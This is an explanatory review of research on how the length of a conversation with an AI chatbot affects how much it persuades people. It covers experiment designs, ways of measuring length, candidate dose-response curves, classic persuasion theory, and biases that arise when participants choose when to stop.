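# How conversation length affects persuasion by AI chatbots

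## How AI persuasion conversations are run and how their length is measured

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text that can converse in writing on almost any subject. When instructed to persuade someone, it will argue, answer objections and offer evidence for as long as that person keeps replying. Since 2024, researchers have tested how well this works on tens of thousands of people, on topics including conspiracy theories, immigration policy, presidential candidates and charitable giving. Participants usually changed their minds, at least slightly and at least temporarily.

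A short chat with a chatbot persuades people nearly as much as a long one if most of the change in their views comes in the first minute or two. But if each further minute adds as much as the one before, the people who talk to a chatbot longest are the ones it could persuade most.

Researchers use the medical term *dose* for the amount of persuasive conversation a person receives. The *dose-response curve* shows how much attitudes would change on average if everyone received a given dose. The *marginal return* is the extra change from one more unit of dose, and the curve reaches a *plateau* where the marginal return is close to zero.

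### A standard experiment

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used a design that most later studies broadly share. They asked American adults to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they saw for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, condensed each description into a short statement. Each participant then rated their statement from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).

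The researchers then randomly assigned 60 percent of the believers to a chat in which the model, given their written reasons and rating, tried to talk them out of the theory. The other 40 percent, the control group, had a chat of the same form about a neutral topic. Both chats ran for three rounds, and afterwards everyone rated the same statement again. In the paper's first study, belief fell 16.8 points more in the persuasion group than in the control group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 13.8 to 19.7.

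The study includes a control group because ratings can change without persuasion. Someone who answers the same question twice may have thought it over in between, guessed what the researchers hope to see, or put the slider in a slightly different place. The same things happen in the control group, where belief dropped by about 1 percent of its starting level, compared with about 21 percent among people the chatbot tried to persuade. Very little of the change therefore came from being asked twice.

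Random assignment keeps participants from choosing their own conversation. If they could choose, those who already had doubts might pick the debunking one, and that group would look easier to persuade than people in general. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured, so any difference in their later ratings that is too large to be due to chance must come from the conversation.

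That difference in average ratings is the *persuasive effect*, usually stated in percentage points (pp) on the 0–100 scale. In practice researchers estimate it with a regression of roughly this form:

rating after = a + b × persuaded + c × rating before

Here "persuaded" equals 1 for people in the persuasive chat and 0 for the control group, and b is the persuasive effect. Including the earlier rating makes the estimate of b more precise by accounting for people's different starting points, but does not change what b measures.

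Control groups vary across studies. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed the control group an unrelated video. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied the 2024 US presidential election by comparing people who talked with a pro-Harris model to people who talked with a pro-Trump one. That experiment had no neutral chat, so the gap between the groups combines two persuasive effects in opposite directions. In the same team's experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics, the control model argued that cats are better than dogs.

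The conspiracy experiment randomly assigned whether participants talked with a persuasive model, but everyone got three rounds. The 16.8 points are therefore the effect of a three-round persuasive chat compared with none. This is one point on a dose-response curve, so it doesn't show how the effect changes with conversation length.

### What counts as length

The most common unit of length is the *turn*, which is one message from the participant plus the AI's reply. Costello and Lin and their colleagues call this a "round". Chen and colleagues instead count each side's messages separately and report a median of four from the participant and five from the chatbot. That equals four turns plus one extra chatbot message, which was probably an opening line.

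Some studies also give the model text from the participant that they don't count toward the conversation's length. Costello and colleagues passed the participant's written reasons to the model as the first message, but did not count that message in the three rounds. Lin and colleagues did much the same with two written answers about the voter's most important issue. In a three-turn chat of this kind, the model has a paragraph or two of the person's own views before the first counted turn, unlike in a three-turn chat that starts without them.

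Turns are easy to count, but dose can also be measured in minutes, words written by the participant, words written by the AI, fact-checkable claims made by the AI, or separate sessions. These measures don't rise and fall together, so the choice among them matters.

Conversations with similar numbers of turns can contain very different amounts of AI text. The clearest example comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared language models with human persuaders, including championship debaters. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace, with short messages and a pause before each. The restricted and unrestricted chats had almost the same number of turns, at 6.4 and 6.5. But the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message and the restricted one 55, or around 1,900 words per conversation against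 350, a more than fivefold difference. The unrestricted AI also made about 37 fact-checkable claims, compared with about 12 for the restricted one.

Minutes are also an imperfect measure of length, because they include time spent waiting for replies, which makes them hard to compare between conditions. The restricted AI took 92 seconds on average to send a message, so a participant in that condition spent nearly ten minutes of the chat waiting. The unrestricted AI replied in under a second, and its participants presumably spent their time reading.

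Differences in length are larger between studies. The chatbot wrote a median of 258 words per conversation in Chen and colleagues' first experiment and 281 in their second, both fewer than the unrestricted AI in the 2026 study wrote in a single average reply. The number of claims varies just as much. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 5.6 claims in conversations of about seven turns, whereas the newer models made 37 in a slightly shorter exchange.

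The number of words participants type reflects effort more than exposure. Participants typed a median of 98.5 words in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, or about 25 per message. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) required at least 50 words in the opening message alone for *Talk2AI*, a dataset of conversations between Italian adults and four language models. They also gave participants on-screen cards suggesting ways to challenge the AI, partly so that people would have enough to say for the whole chat.

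The coarsest unit of length is the *session*, which is one complete conversation. Participants in *Talk2AI* had four sessions, a week apart, on the same topic with the same model, so they were repeatedly exposed to persuasion on that topic. Many of the people in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues also had several conversations (18,978 conversations from 6,923 people), but within each study every conversation was about a different issue, so the additional conversations did not increase a person's exposure on any one issue.

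### The lengths researchers have used

The table converts the main studies to turns as defined above.

| Study | Turns | Minutes | Who set the length | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costello and colleagues | 3 | 8.4 (mean) | Researchers | Belief in own conspiracy theory, 0–100 |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | 3 | about 6 | Researchers | Preference between Harris and Trump, 0–100 |
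| Chen and colleagues | 4 (median) | – | Unclear | Policy support, five-point scale |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, Studies 1–3 | 6 (median), range 2–10 | 14 (median) | Participants | Policy support, 0–100 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, Study 4 | 5 (median), range 2–10 | 10 (median) | Participants | Share of a £1 bonus donated |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 7 (mean), range 2–10 | 9 (mean) | Participants | Policy support, 0–100 |
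| Carrillo and colleagues | 10 in each of 4 sessions | – | Researchers | Own report of opinion change |

Science News reported the six-minute figure for the US election experiment in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The 14-minute figure for the 2026 study covers conversations with both human and AI persuaders. The debaters spent about a minute and a half on each reply, which helps explain how six turns in that study could last longer than seven turns in 2025.

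Researchers who set the conversation length mostly did so for practical reasons. Costello and colleagues say they chose three rounds to balance substantive dialogue against limits on study time and participants' engagement. Every participant in that experiment had three rounds, so the study did not measure what a fourth would have added.

When participants chose the length of a chat, they did so within limits. In both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants had to stay for two turns, could leave at any point after that, and had to stop at ten. In the 2025 study, they were paid the same whether they stayed or left, and they stayed for seven turns on average. The people who stayed may differ from those who left, so comparing short chats with long ones may not show the effect of length. Because of the limits, the data include no one-turn chats, and anyone who would have continued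 past ten turns is recorded as stopping at ten.

For Chen and colleagues' experiments the table says "unclear" because a median does not settle who or what ended the conversation.

Participants can also leave before a fixed-length conversation ends. Carrillo and colleagues recorded 5,214 sessions and discarded those that fell short of the full ten turns, some of them cut off by connection failures, which left 4,447. Further checks, including the requirement to finish all four weeks, left 770 of the 2,644 people who had registered. The ten-turn figure is accurate for those 770, a group selected partly for completing four ten-turn conversations.

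In the peer-review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee raised the same worry about the US election experiment, asking whether everyone had used all three rounds fully and whether those willing to continue might also be more open to language models. Dropout was much lower in this experiment. Of the 2,457 people who answered the opening questions, 2,306 finished, and Lin and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between versions of the chat. Even if dropout was equal across versions, those who finished could still have been more open to language models than those who left, but with 6 percent missing, the distortion is probably modest.

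### Why the studies do not line up into a curve

The studies in the table range from three turns to ten, but comparing their persuasive effects shows no consistent trend with length. Costello and colleagues' three-turn chat moved people 16.8 points. The AI in the first two 2026 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues moved them 13.9 points in about six turns, and the average AI condition in their 2025 study moved them 9.4 points in about seven. In these three results, longer conversations appear to persuade people less. But Lin and colleagues' chats also ran for three turns, and according to Science News, Harris voters who talked with the pro-Trump model shifted by almost four points. If that result replaces Costello and colleagues' as the three-turn figure, persuasion appears to more than triple between the third turn and the sixth.

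The two three-turn studies had conversations of the same length but differed in their topics and participants. One concerned conspiracy theories and admitted only people who rated their belief in their theory above the midpoint, so every participant had a lot of room to lower their rating. The other concerned two of the most famous politicians in the world, a few months before an election. Starting position alone can make a large difference to the measured effect. In the 2025 study, the average effect was 9.4 points across all participants but 15.2 among those who initially disagreed with the AI's position.

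The persuasive effect also depends on the model and its instructions. In the 2025 study, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by about 3.5 points in a direct comparison. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence, rather than just to be as persuasive as possible, raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. In *Talk2AI*, the added instructions were to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, keep later replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject.

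The studies also measure persuasion on different scales. Chen and colleagues' chatbot moved people 0.363 points on a five-point agreement scale. That is about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but the conversion assumes that people shift their answers as readily when choosing among five boxes as when dragging a slider, which nobody has shown. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* used three turns and a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 meant accepting the consensus among economists. Carrillo and colleagues asked people after each chat how far it had changed their views, and had no neutral chat for comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues report their donation result in percentage points of a £1 bonus, so one point is a penny.

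Repeating a study with conversations of the same length can still produce a different effect. Costello and colleagues first found an effect of 16.8 points with their three-turn design. When they ran it again with a reworded opening question and no preliminary questionnaire about conspiracy theories, the effect was 12.3 points. A further three-turn run with participants from a less attentive survey panel found an effect of 11.0 points.

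The two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues are the most similar pair in the table. Both recruited British adults from the same online platform, used 0–100 ratings of policy statements and let people leave after two turns. Chats in the later study had slightly fewer turns, but the effect was 4.5 points larger. The shorter chats are unlikely to explain this, because the later study also used newer models and gave all of them the fact-heavy instructions that the earlier study gave to only some. Statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of length from such differences, because the six papers in the table differ in more ways than there are papers.

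## What theories of persuasion predict about longer conversations

Theories of persuasion make different predictions about longer conversations. Depending on the theory, the tenth turn should move a person as much as the first, hardly at all, or back towards their original view. Comparing existing chatbot studies does not show how persuasion changes with conversation length. Most of the theories are decades older than chatbots and are based on experiments with speeches, essays and advertisements.

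### Four possible curves

In the table, E is the persuasive effect in percentage points, d is the number of turns, and the other letters are constants that researchers would estimate from data. The example constants make every curve pass through 12 points at three turns.

| Curve | Effect (E) | Marginal return | 1 turn | 3 turns | 6 turns | 10 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | bd | b | 4 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
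| Logarithmic | b ln(1 + d) | b/(1 + d) | 6 | 12 | 17 | 21 |
| Saturating | A(1 − e^(−kd)) | kAe^(−kd) | 7 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Rising then falling | bd − cd² | b − 2cd | 5 | 12 | 16 | 9 |

On the linear curve, every turn adds the same four points, so persuasion does not plateau until people reach the end of the rating scale.

On the logarithmic curve, each extra turn adds less than the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. Going from one turn to three adds six points, and the next six points take four more turns. This curve has no plateau either, although a study would appear to find one once an extra turn added less than the study could detect.

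The saturating curve has a ceiling, A, which is 13.7 points in this example. Each turn closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to the ceiling. The constant k sets that share, which is half here. The first turn adds 6.9 points, the second 3.4 and the sixth only 0.2, so the curve levels off around the fifth or sixth turn.

The last curve peaks at six turns. After that, its marginal return is negative, meaning that further conversation undoes some of the earlier change. The formula is only the simplest one with this shape, and its predictions for very long chats are not meant to be taken literally.

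Researchers could not distinguish these curves with a three-turn experiment. Adding a six-turn group would distinguish the linear curve from the others, but the logarithmic curve and the one that falls would still be less than a point apart. Those two differ clearly only at ten turns.

These curves describe averages, and individuals can behave differently. Suppose each turn completely changes the minds of half the people who are still unpersuaded and has no effect on the rest. The average belief then follows a saturating curve exactly, even though nobody's belief changed gradually.

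### What a perfectly rational listener would do

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives a useful baseline. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Each argument against the claim has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the person would be to come across that evidence if the claim were false than if it were true. The person divides their odds by this ratio and converts the result back to a percentage.

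With a ratio of 1.5, the odds fall from 2.33 to 1.56, which is a belief of 61%. Three more independent arguments of the same strength take it to 51%, 41% and 32%. Each argument lowers belief by 9 or 10 points, so it falls in a nearly straight line.

Now suppose the arguments overlap, so that the second relies partly on the same facts as the first, and the third and fourth add even less. If their ratios are 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.1, belief falls to 54%, then 44%, 38% and 36%. The first argument moves the person 16 points and the fourth only 2.

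For this kind of listener, persuasion plateaus only if the arguments weaken or repeat, or if belief nears the end of the scale. If the equally strong arguments continue, for instance, the tenth moves belief only from 5.7% to 3.9%. But this limit can't explain an early plateau in most chatbot studies. After the debunking chats that Costello and colleagues ran, for example, the average participant's belief was still far from zero.

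Arguments in a real chat could easily weaken after the first reply, because a model that has read the participant's reasons in advance, as Costello and colleagues' did, can answer the most important one immediately. But a person who doesn't notice that two arguments rest on the same fact will count it twice, so their belief will follow a straighter path than it should. The calculation also fits policy topics less well, because a rating of how strongly someone supports a policy is not a probability.

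People may average arguments rather than combine them by Bayes' rule. Levin (1974), in *Averaging processes in ratings and choices based on numerical information*, found that people gave more extreme ratings when they had more favorable or unfavorable information, but in a pattern that fitted averaging rather than adding. On this account, people average new information with a neutral starting view. For example, if the starting view weighs as much as two arguments, and each argument supports a position 20 points away from it, the total change after n arguments is 20n/(n + 2). That gives 6.7 points after one argument, 12 after three and 16.7 after ten. Each argument adds less than the one before, even though all are new and equally strong. A weak argument after several strong ones can even reverse some of the change, because it lowers the average.

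### When more arguments help

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) define *elaboration* as careful thinking about the arguments in a message. When people are motivated and able to elaborate, whether they change their minds depends on the quality of the arguments. Otherwise, they rely on cues, such as whether the speaker seems likable or expert. Petty and Cacioppo also hold that attitude change lasts longer when it comes from careful thinking than from cues.

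People can treat the number of arguments in a message as a sign of its strength. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe a rule of thumb that a long message is a strong one. If chatbot users follow this rule, longer conversations would persuade them even when the extra arguments were poor.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested how the number of arguments affected persuasion in 183 American students. They read an interview in which a university administrator gave either two or six arguments for an unpopular position, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think hard about it. The rest expected to discuss a different topic. Six arguments moved students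 2.67 points on a 15-point scale, and two moved them 1.47.

Three times as many arguments therefore produced 1.8 times as much change. Chaiken did not test a message with no arguments, so the study can't show whether later arguments added less than earlier ones. If such a message would have moved nobody, the first two arguments added about 0.7 points each and the next four about 0.3 each. If hearing the administrator's position alone would have moved students by 0.87 points, all six arguments added about 0.3 points each.

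The students also remembered a smaller share of the arguments in the longer interview (2.81 out of six, compared with 1.56 out of two in the shorter one). Their opinions changed by almost the same amount per remembered argument (0.95 and 0.94 points). This suggests that longer messages may persuade less per argument because people take in a smaller share of them. But memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because among students with no reason to think hard about the topic, those who remembered more arguments were barely more likely to have changed their opinion.

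Chaiken predicted that extra arguments would matter only to the students who expected to discuss the topic, and the effect was statistically significant only in that group. However, the other students also changed their opinions more after six arguments, and the difference in the effect between the two groups could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.24).

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo reported a different pattern using messages that proposed a new graduation exam, to begin either the following year or in ten years. The messages contained either three or nine arguments, according to Wood and colleagues. *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, reports that the number of arguments influenced students the exam would not affect, while the quality of the arguments influenced students it would affect. Among the affected students, adding strong arguments increased persuasion and adding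 weak ones reduced it. Averaging those two results would make length appear to have no effect.

A later experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987), made students care about the topic by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. It again compared nine arguments with three and found no significant overall effect of the number of arguments on any measure. This result can fit elaboration theory because the arguments were of moderate quality, and moderate arguments may prompt about as many objections as agreeable thoughts. But it also shows that the advantage of longer messages is not very reliable.

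Persuasion should level off much earlier if people rely on cues other than length, such as a speaker's likability. In another experiment, with 80 Toronto students, Chaiken compared one argument from a likable speaker with five from an unlikable one. When the proposal would take effect only years later, the likable speaker's single argument moved students 4.68 points, and the unlikable speaker's five moved them 2.18. Because the design changed likability and the number of arguments together, it can't separate their effects. But a chatbot's manner is obvious from its first reply, so if people respond mainly to manner, most of the movement should come in the first turn.

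### Repetition, resistance and fatigue

The best-known evidence that repeating a message first increases and then reduces agreement is *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion* (Cacioppo and Petty, 1979). In the first experiment, people heard the same message one, three or five times in succession, or not at all. In the second, they heard it one, three or five times. Both experiments found this pattern, whether or not the message supported what people already thought.

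The second experiment also examined listeners' thoughts. Florida International University's *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?* reports that 193 students listened through headphones to a case for more university funding. One version promised that tuition would not rise, and the other said it would rise by $70 a quarter. The students rated their agreement on a 15-point scale, then had three minutes to list what they had thought while listening. Two judges classified these thoughts as favorable, unfavorable or neutral.

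Students listed fewer objections after three hearings than after one, but the number rose again after five. Irrelevant thoughts became steadily more common with each increase in repetition. The number of arguments a student could recall was almost unrelated to how much they agreed. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that moderate repetition gives people time to see the merits of an argument, while further repetition bores or annoys them until they look for faults. Because the study tested only one, three and five hearings, agreement could have peaked at two, three or four.

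A chatbot writes new text at each turn and responds to what the person said, so five turns with it differ from five playings of a recording. The experiment is most relevant to chats in which the person keeps restating an objection and the model keeps rephrasing its answer. Schuman (1990), who studied two ways of varying advertisements for the same product, noted that researchers had tested repeated identical advertisements far more often than varied ones. The classic experiments therefore provide little evidence about when new arguments would stop working.

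Repetition can make people think more or less carefully about a message. According to Claypool and colleagues (2004), an experiment by Garcia-Marques and Mackie found that people analyzed a familiar message less carefully than a new one. Claypool and colleagues attribute the difference to personal relevance, with repetition encouraging careful thought about topics that matter to the person and discouraging it about topics that don't. So as a chatbot repeats itself, an uninterested person might keep moving towards its view, while an interested one might notice that its arguments were becoming less convincing.

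Three kinds of resistance could bend the curve downwards. *Counterarguing* is coming up with objections to a message, *reactance* is resisting a message because it feels like pressure, and *message fatigue* is weariness with hearing about a subject. Reactance can start at the first message, which would lower the whole curve. Fatigue takes time to build up, so it should appear late. It may also produce a plateau rather than a reversal, since a person who has stopped reading has no new reason to change their mind in either direction.

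An average can hide such resistance. In a 2023 study, So and Song repeatedly showed 845 people messages about limiting climate change. They compared two effects of repetition, fatigue and the ease of reading something familiar, and found that the influence of each depended on whether a person already favored the message's position. Repetition increased persuasion among people who already favored it. If people who already agree with a chatbot keep moving towards its position while those who disagree move away, the average can look like a plateau even though both groups are still changing their views.

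None of this work specifies how many turns it takes before persuasion declines. Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, observe that theories of repeated exposure mostly do not specify how negative reactions develop over time. A theory that predicts only an eventual decline is therefore compatible with persuasion growing steadily for ten turns.

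### Why movement might come late

Early turns could also be the least effective, possibly because trust takes time to build. A person may discount a chatbot's first claims and take later ones more seriously after it has conceded a point or answered a question well. In the Bayesian example, growing trust raises the likelihood ratio of each successive argument. Reversing the order of the four overlapping ratios, to 1.1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2, gives beliefs of 68%, 63%, 53% and 36%. The final belief is the same as before, but most of the change now comes from the later arguments.

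Hidden objections can have the same effect. Suppose someone has three separate reasons for a belief, considers each 50% likely to be right, and thinks any one would be enough to prove it. Their confidence is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Refuting one reason lowers it to 75%, refuting a second lowers it to 50%, and refuting the third leaves them with no grounds for the belief. If people mention only one reason at the start, a short chat won't reach the other two.

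Strong initial certainty also slows persuasion at the start. Five equal arguments with a ratio of 1.5 lower a person's certainty from 95% to 93%, 89%, 85%, 79% and then 71%, so each argument has a larger effect than the one before. With more arguments, belief follows an S-shaped curve, falling slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it approaches zero. A three-turn experiment on committed believers could therefore underestimate how much a longer conversation would persuade them.

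The argument that a chatbot can keep persuading people late in a conversation depends on the chatbot continuing to earn their trust and on people continuing to reveal what really supports their view. But a factual error could make people trust the chatbot less, and many people can't say which of their reasons matters most. Writing out an objection might also make someone more attached to it.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

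Belief change can level off in the same way whether the chatbot runs out of arguments or the participant runs out of patience. To tell these causes apart, researchers could wait until belief stops moving and then have the chatbot make a strong argument it has not used. If belief moved again, that would show the chatbot had run short of arguments. Researchers could also test for fatigue by giving participants a break, which should make them responsive again if they were tired but not if the chatbot had only old points to make.

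Adding weak arguments to a conversation would help distinguish the length cue from elaboration, or careful thinking about the arguments. If people take length as a sign of strength, the extra arguments should still persuade them, whereas people who think carefully should become less convinced. Shuffling a fixed set of arguments would help explain why persuasion levels off in ordinary chats. If the first argument has the largest effect regardless of which one it is, people are probably averaging the arguments or losing attention. If one particular argument produces the largest shift wherever it appears, the leveling off may occur because models use their best arguments first.

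Researchers can test the Bayesian account by comparing people with different starting beliefs. If each rating p is converted into log-odds, ln(p/(100 − p)), equally strong independent arguments should produce a straight line from any starting point. On the ordinary scale, belief that starts at 95 should fall faster at first and then more slowly, while belief that starts at 60 should slow its fall almost from the start. Researchers could check this by having people rate their belief and trust during the chat, which would also show whether trust rises before a late shift in belief.

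Participants' messages can help distinguish irritation from boredom. An irritated person should write more objections as their agreement falls, while a bored person should write shorter replies as their belief stays the same. But researchers can observe a reversal only if irritated people stay in the conversation. When participants can leave at any time, those whose agreement is about to fall are likely to leave first, so the decline may never appear in the data.

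## Chats that participants end when they choose

If participants can leave a chat whenever they like, a single experiment produces conversations of different lengths. In the third experiment of the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, participants sent a persuasive model 5.8 messages on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. An analyst could plot attitude change against the number of turns and fit a line.

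When participants choose when to end a chat, different people supply the data at each length, which is called *self-selection*. A line plotting persuasion against the number of turns is therefore not a dose-response curve. People who stayed for eight turns may have differed from those who left after two before the chat began, or the chat may have affected the two groups differently. Either difference could make the line slope even if extra turns had no effect.

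### How the correlation misleads

A hypothetical chatbot does all its persuading in the first two turns. Half of its users find the topic interesting, shift their views by 12 points, and stay for eight turns because they enjoy the discussion. The other half find it dull, shift by 4 points, and leave after two turns. The long chats show 8 points more change and are six turns longer, so a line plotting change in views against chat length rises by 8/6, or about 1.3 points per turn.

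Six more turns would leave the bored users at 4 points, but a campaign that trusted this line would try to keep them talking because it would expect them to reach 12.

More generally, suppose a person's attitude change is bT + s, where T is the number of turns, b is the true marginal return and s is how far the person would move regardless of length. The slope of the best-fitting line is then

slope = b + cov(T, s)/var(T)

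The second term is the bias, which is positive when the people who stay longer are also easier to persuade. In the example, b is 0, the covariance is 12 and the variance is 9, which gives 0 + 12/9 = 1.33. A larger sample would estimate the 1.33 more precisely but would not bring it closer to zero.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Suppose some people move 4 points per turn and leave after three turns because the chatbot has convinced them, while others move half a point per turn and argue for all ten turns they are allowed. The first group moves 12 points and the second 5, so a line plotting opinion change against the number of turns falls by one point per turn. A reader could conclude that longer conversations make people less persuaded, even though every turn moved every participant towards the chatbot's position.

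A real sample could contain all four kinds of people.

| Participants | Turns before leaving | Attitude change | True effect of the later turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interested | 8 | 12 | None |
| Uninterested | 2 | 4 | None |
| Quickly convinced | 3 | 12 | 4 points each |
| Stubborn | 10 | 5 | 0.5 points each |

With equal numbers of each, the slope is almost zero, at 0.006 points per turn. So neither a correlation near zero nor a positive one shows whether length matters.

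There is some evidence that traits of this kind affect persuasion. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports, in its replies to referees, that the chats had larger effects on people who trusted AI more and smaller effects on people who were more involved in politics. Everyone in those experiments had three turns. But in a chat without a fixed length, people who trust AI might well talk for longer, which would raise the slope. People who follow politics closely might also talk for longer, which would lower it. Nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger.

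The two biases also arise at different times. A questionnaire before the chat could measure interest in the topic, at least roughly, but not whether the third reply convinced someone, because that hadn't happened yet.

### Adjusting for length in a randomized experiment

Adjusting for conversation length can bias a study's results even if participants were randomly assigned to different versions of a chatbot. If the version affects how long people stay, people who have equally long chats with different versions may not be comparable. Statisticians call this error *post-treatment bias*. Analysts may make the adjustment because comparing versions at equal length seems fairer when one holds people's attention longer.

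Suppose chatbot A lectures, chatbot B asks questions, and the two are equally persuasive. Half the participants are open-minded and move 12 points with either chatbot, and the other half are closed-minded and move 4. The average is 8 points for both chatbots, so a plain comparison of the two randomized groups correctly finds no difference.

Now suppose open-minded people have long chats with either chatbot. Closed-minded people all leave A early, but half of them stay with B because of its questions. Everyone in a long chat with A is open-minded, so the average change in those chats is 12 points. The long chats with B also include some closed-minded people, which lowers the average to 9.3. In the short chats, the average is 4 for both chatbots. A regression that adjusts for whether the chat was long would make B appear 1.7 points less persuasive than A, and that difference would come entirely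 from the adjustment. Discarding the short chats before the analysis is even worse, because it leaves only the comparison of 12 with 9.3.

This problem can easily arise, because people stay in persuasive chats for a different length of time than in neutral ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for both kinds of chat. In the first experiment, participants sent it an average of 7.5 messages when it argued about politics and 7.2 when it discussed a neutral topic, such as cats or phones. The averages were 5.9 and 5.3 in the second experiment, and 5.7 and 5.0 in the third. These gaps are small, but an analyst who adjusted for length would still be comparing people who chose to continue a political argument with people who chose to continue a neutral chat.

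### What the studies with chosen lengths found

The supplement to the 2025 study gives the average chat length for each version of the AI, but it lists no analysis of how each participant's attitude change related to the length of their chat. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the groups that used them are comparable.

They gave each chatbot one of eight instructions. These included the basic one (to be as persuasive as possible), the fact-heavy one, and *deep canvassing*, which means drawing out the other person's views before making any argument. The table shows the average number of messages participants sent, which is roughly the number of turns. The figures cover the first chat in experiment 1, the open-source models in experiment 2 and the main group of models in experiment 3.

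| Instruction | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Persuasion compared with the basic instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep canvassing | 7.7 | 5.8 | 6.7 | Lower |
| Basic | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 | – |
| Facts and evidence | 6.7 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 2.3 points higher |

Deep canvassing produced the longest chats of the eight instructions in each experiment but persuaded people less than the basic instruction did. The fact-heavy chats were shorter than the basic ones and persuaded people more.

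Chats also became shorter but more persuasive with *reward modeling*, in which a second model picks the reply it predicts will be most persuasive from at least a dozen candidates. With the open-source models in the second experiment, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points. Participants sent the larger of those models 5.1 messages per chat instead of 5.4, and the smaller one 4.8 instead of 5.4. Across the two experiments that used it, reward modeling shortened the average chat in eight of the nine comparisons with an unmodified model.

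These results rule out the idea that whatever keeps people talking also persuades them. They don't show that extra turns are useless, because the instructions changed both what the AI said and how long people stayed. A deep-canvassing chatbot asks questions in its early turns, so it might not say until its seventh turn what another chatbot would say in its fourth. Chats may have been shorter under reward modeling because convinced people left early, or because good answers left participants with less to ask.

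*Chats with a goal-setting coach.* One trial with a different purpose did measure the correlation between chat length and its outcome. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire, or with no support. Two weeks later, participants rated their own progress on a seven-point scale. Those who used the coach averaged 3.45, and those with no support averaged 3.02.

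Sessions with the coach lasted 21.9 minutes on average and contained about 49 messages, or perhaps 24 turns if that count includes the coach's messages. The coach followed four set phases, so session length depended on how much and how fast people wrote, as well as on any wish to continue. The correlations with length among the 107 users in the analysis were as follows, with an asterisk marking statistically significant ones.

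| | Felt accountable | Specific goals | Progress after two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes | 0.22* | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Messages | 0.02 | 0.24* | 0.01 |

Neither measure of length was clearly related to progress, and Schimpf and colleagues conclude that the data do not establish a dose-response relationship. But the sample is too small to rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between minutes and progress runs from about −0.10 to 0.27. At the top of that range, an extra ten minutes would be associated with about 0.38 more points of progress, nearly as much as the difference between the coach and no support. A study would need around 970 people to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.09.

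Self-selection could also be hiding a real benefit of longer conversations, because people with vague or difficult goals may need longer to settle on them and then make less progress. Even a clear result would have been only indirect evidence about persuasion, because goal progress is not an attitude.

Even when a study fixes the number of turns, participants can still choose how much to write in each one. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants sent three messages of any length. According to *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Americans wrote about 32 words in their first message and 1.4 fewer in each one after that. Canadians started at about 24 words and wrote 0.9 fewer each time. Poles started at about 15 and showed no reliable decline. The researchers took this as a sign that people used all three rounds to similar extents, which seems fair for a drop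 of less than 5 percent per round.

They did not relate the number of words to attitude change. Such a correlation would have had the same weakness as one with turns, since people who write long messages to a chatbot may be easier or harder to persuade than people who write short ones.

The best-known evidence on conversations that participants end when they choose comes from debates between people. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards the successful challenger a "delta". *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) compared how often challengers won a delta with how many times they and the poster had replied to each other. Challengers who had some back-and-forth with the poster succeeded more often than those who had none, but the success rate fell in longer exchanges, and after about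 five rounds challengers had almost no chance.

Both of the biases above could produce the peak after a few turns, so it may not reflect a dose-response relationship. Posters are more likely to answer a comment that interests them, so the exchanges with no reply include many arguments that would never have worked. A poster who has changed their mind has little reason to keep arguing, so the longest exchanges are mostly those in which the earlier comments failed.

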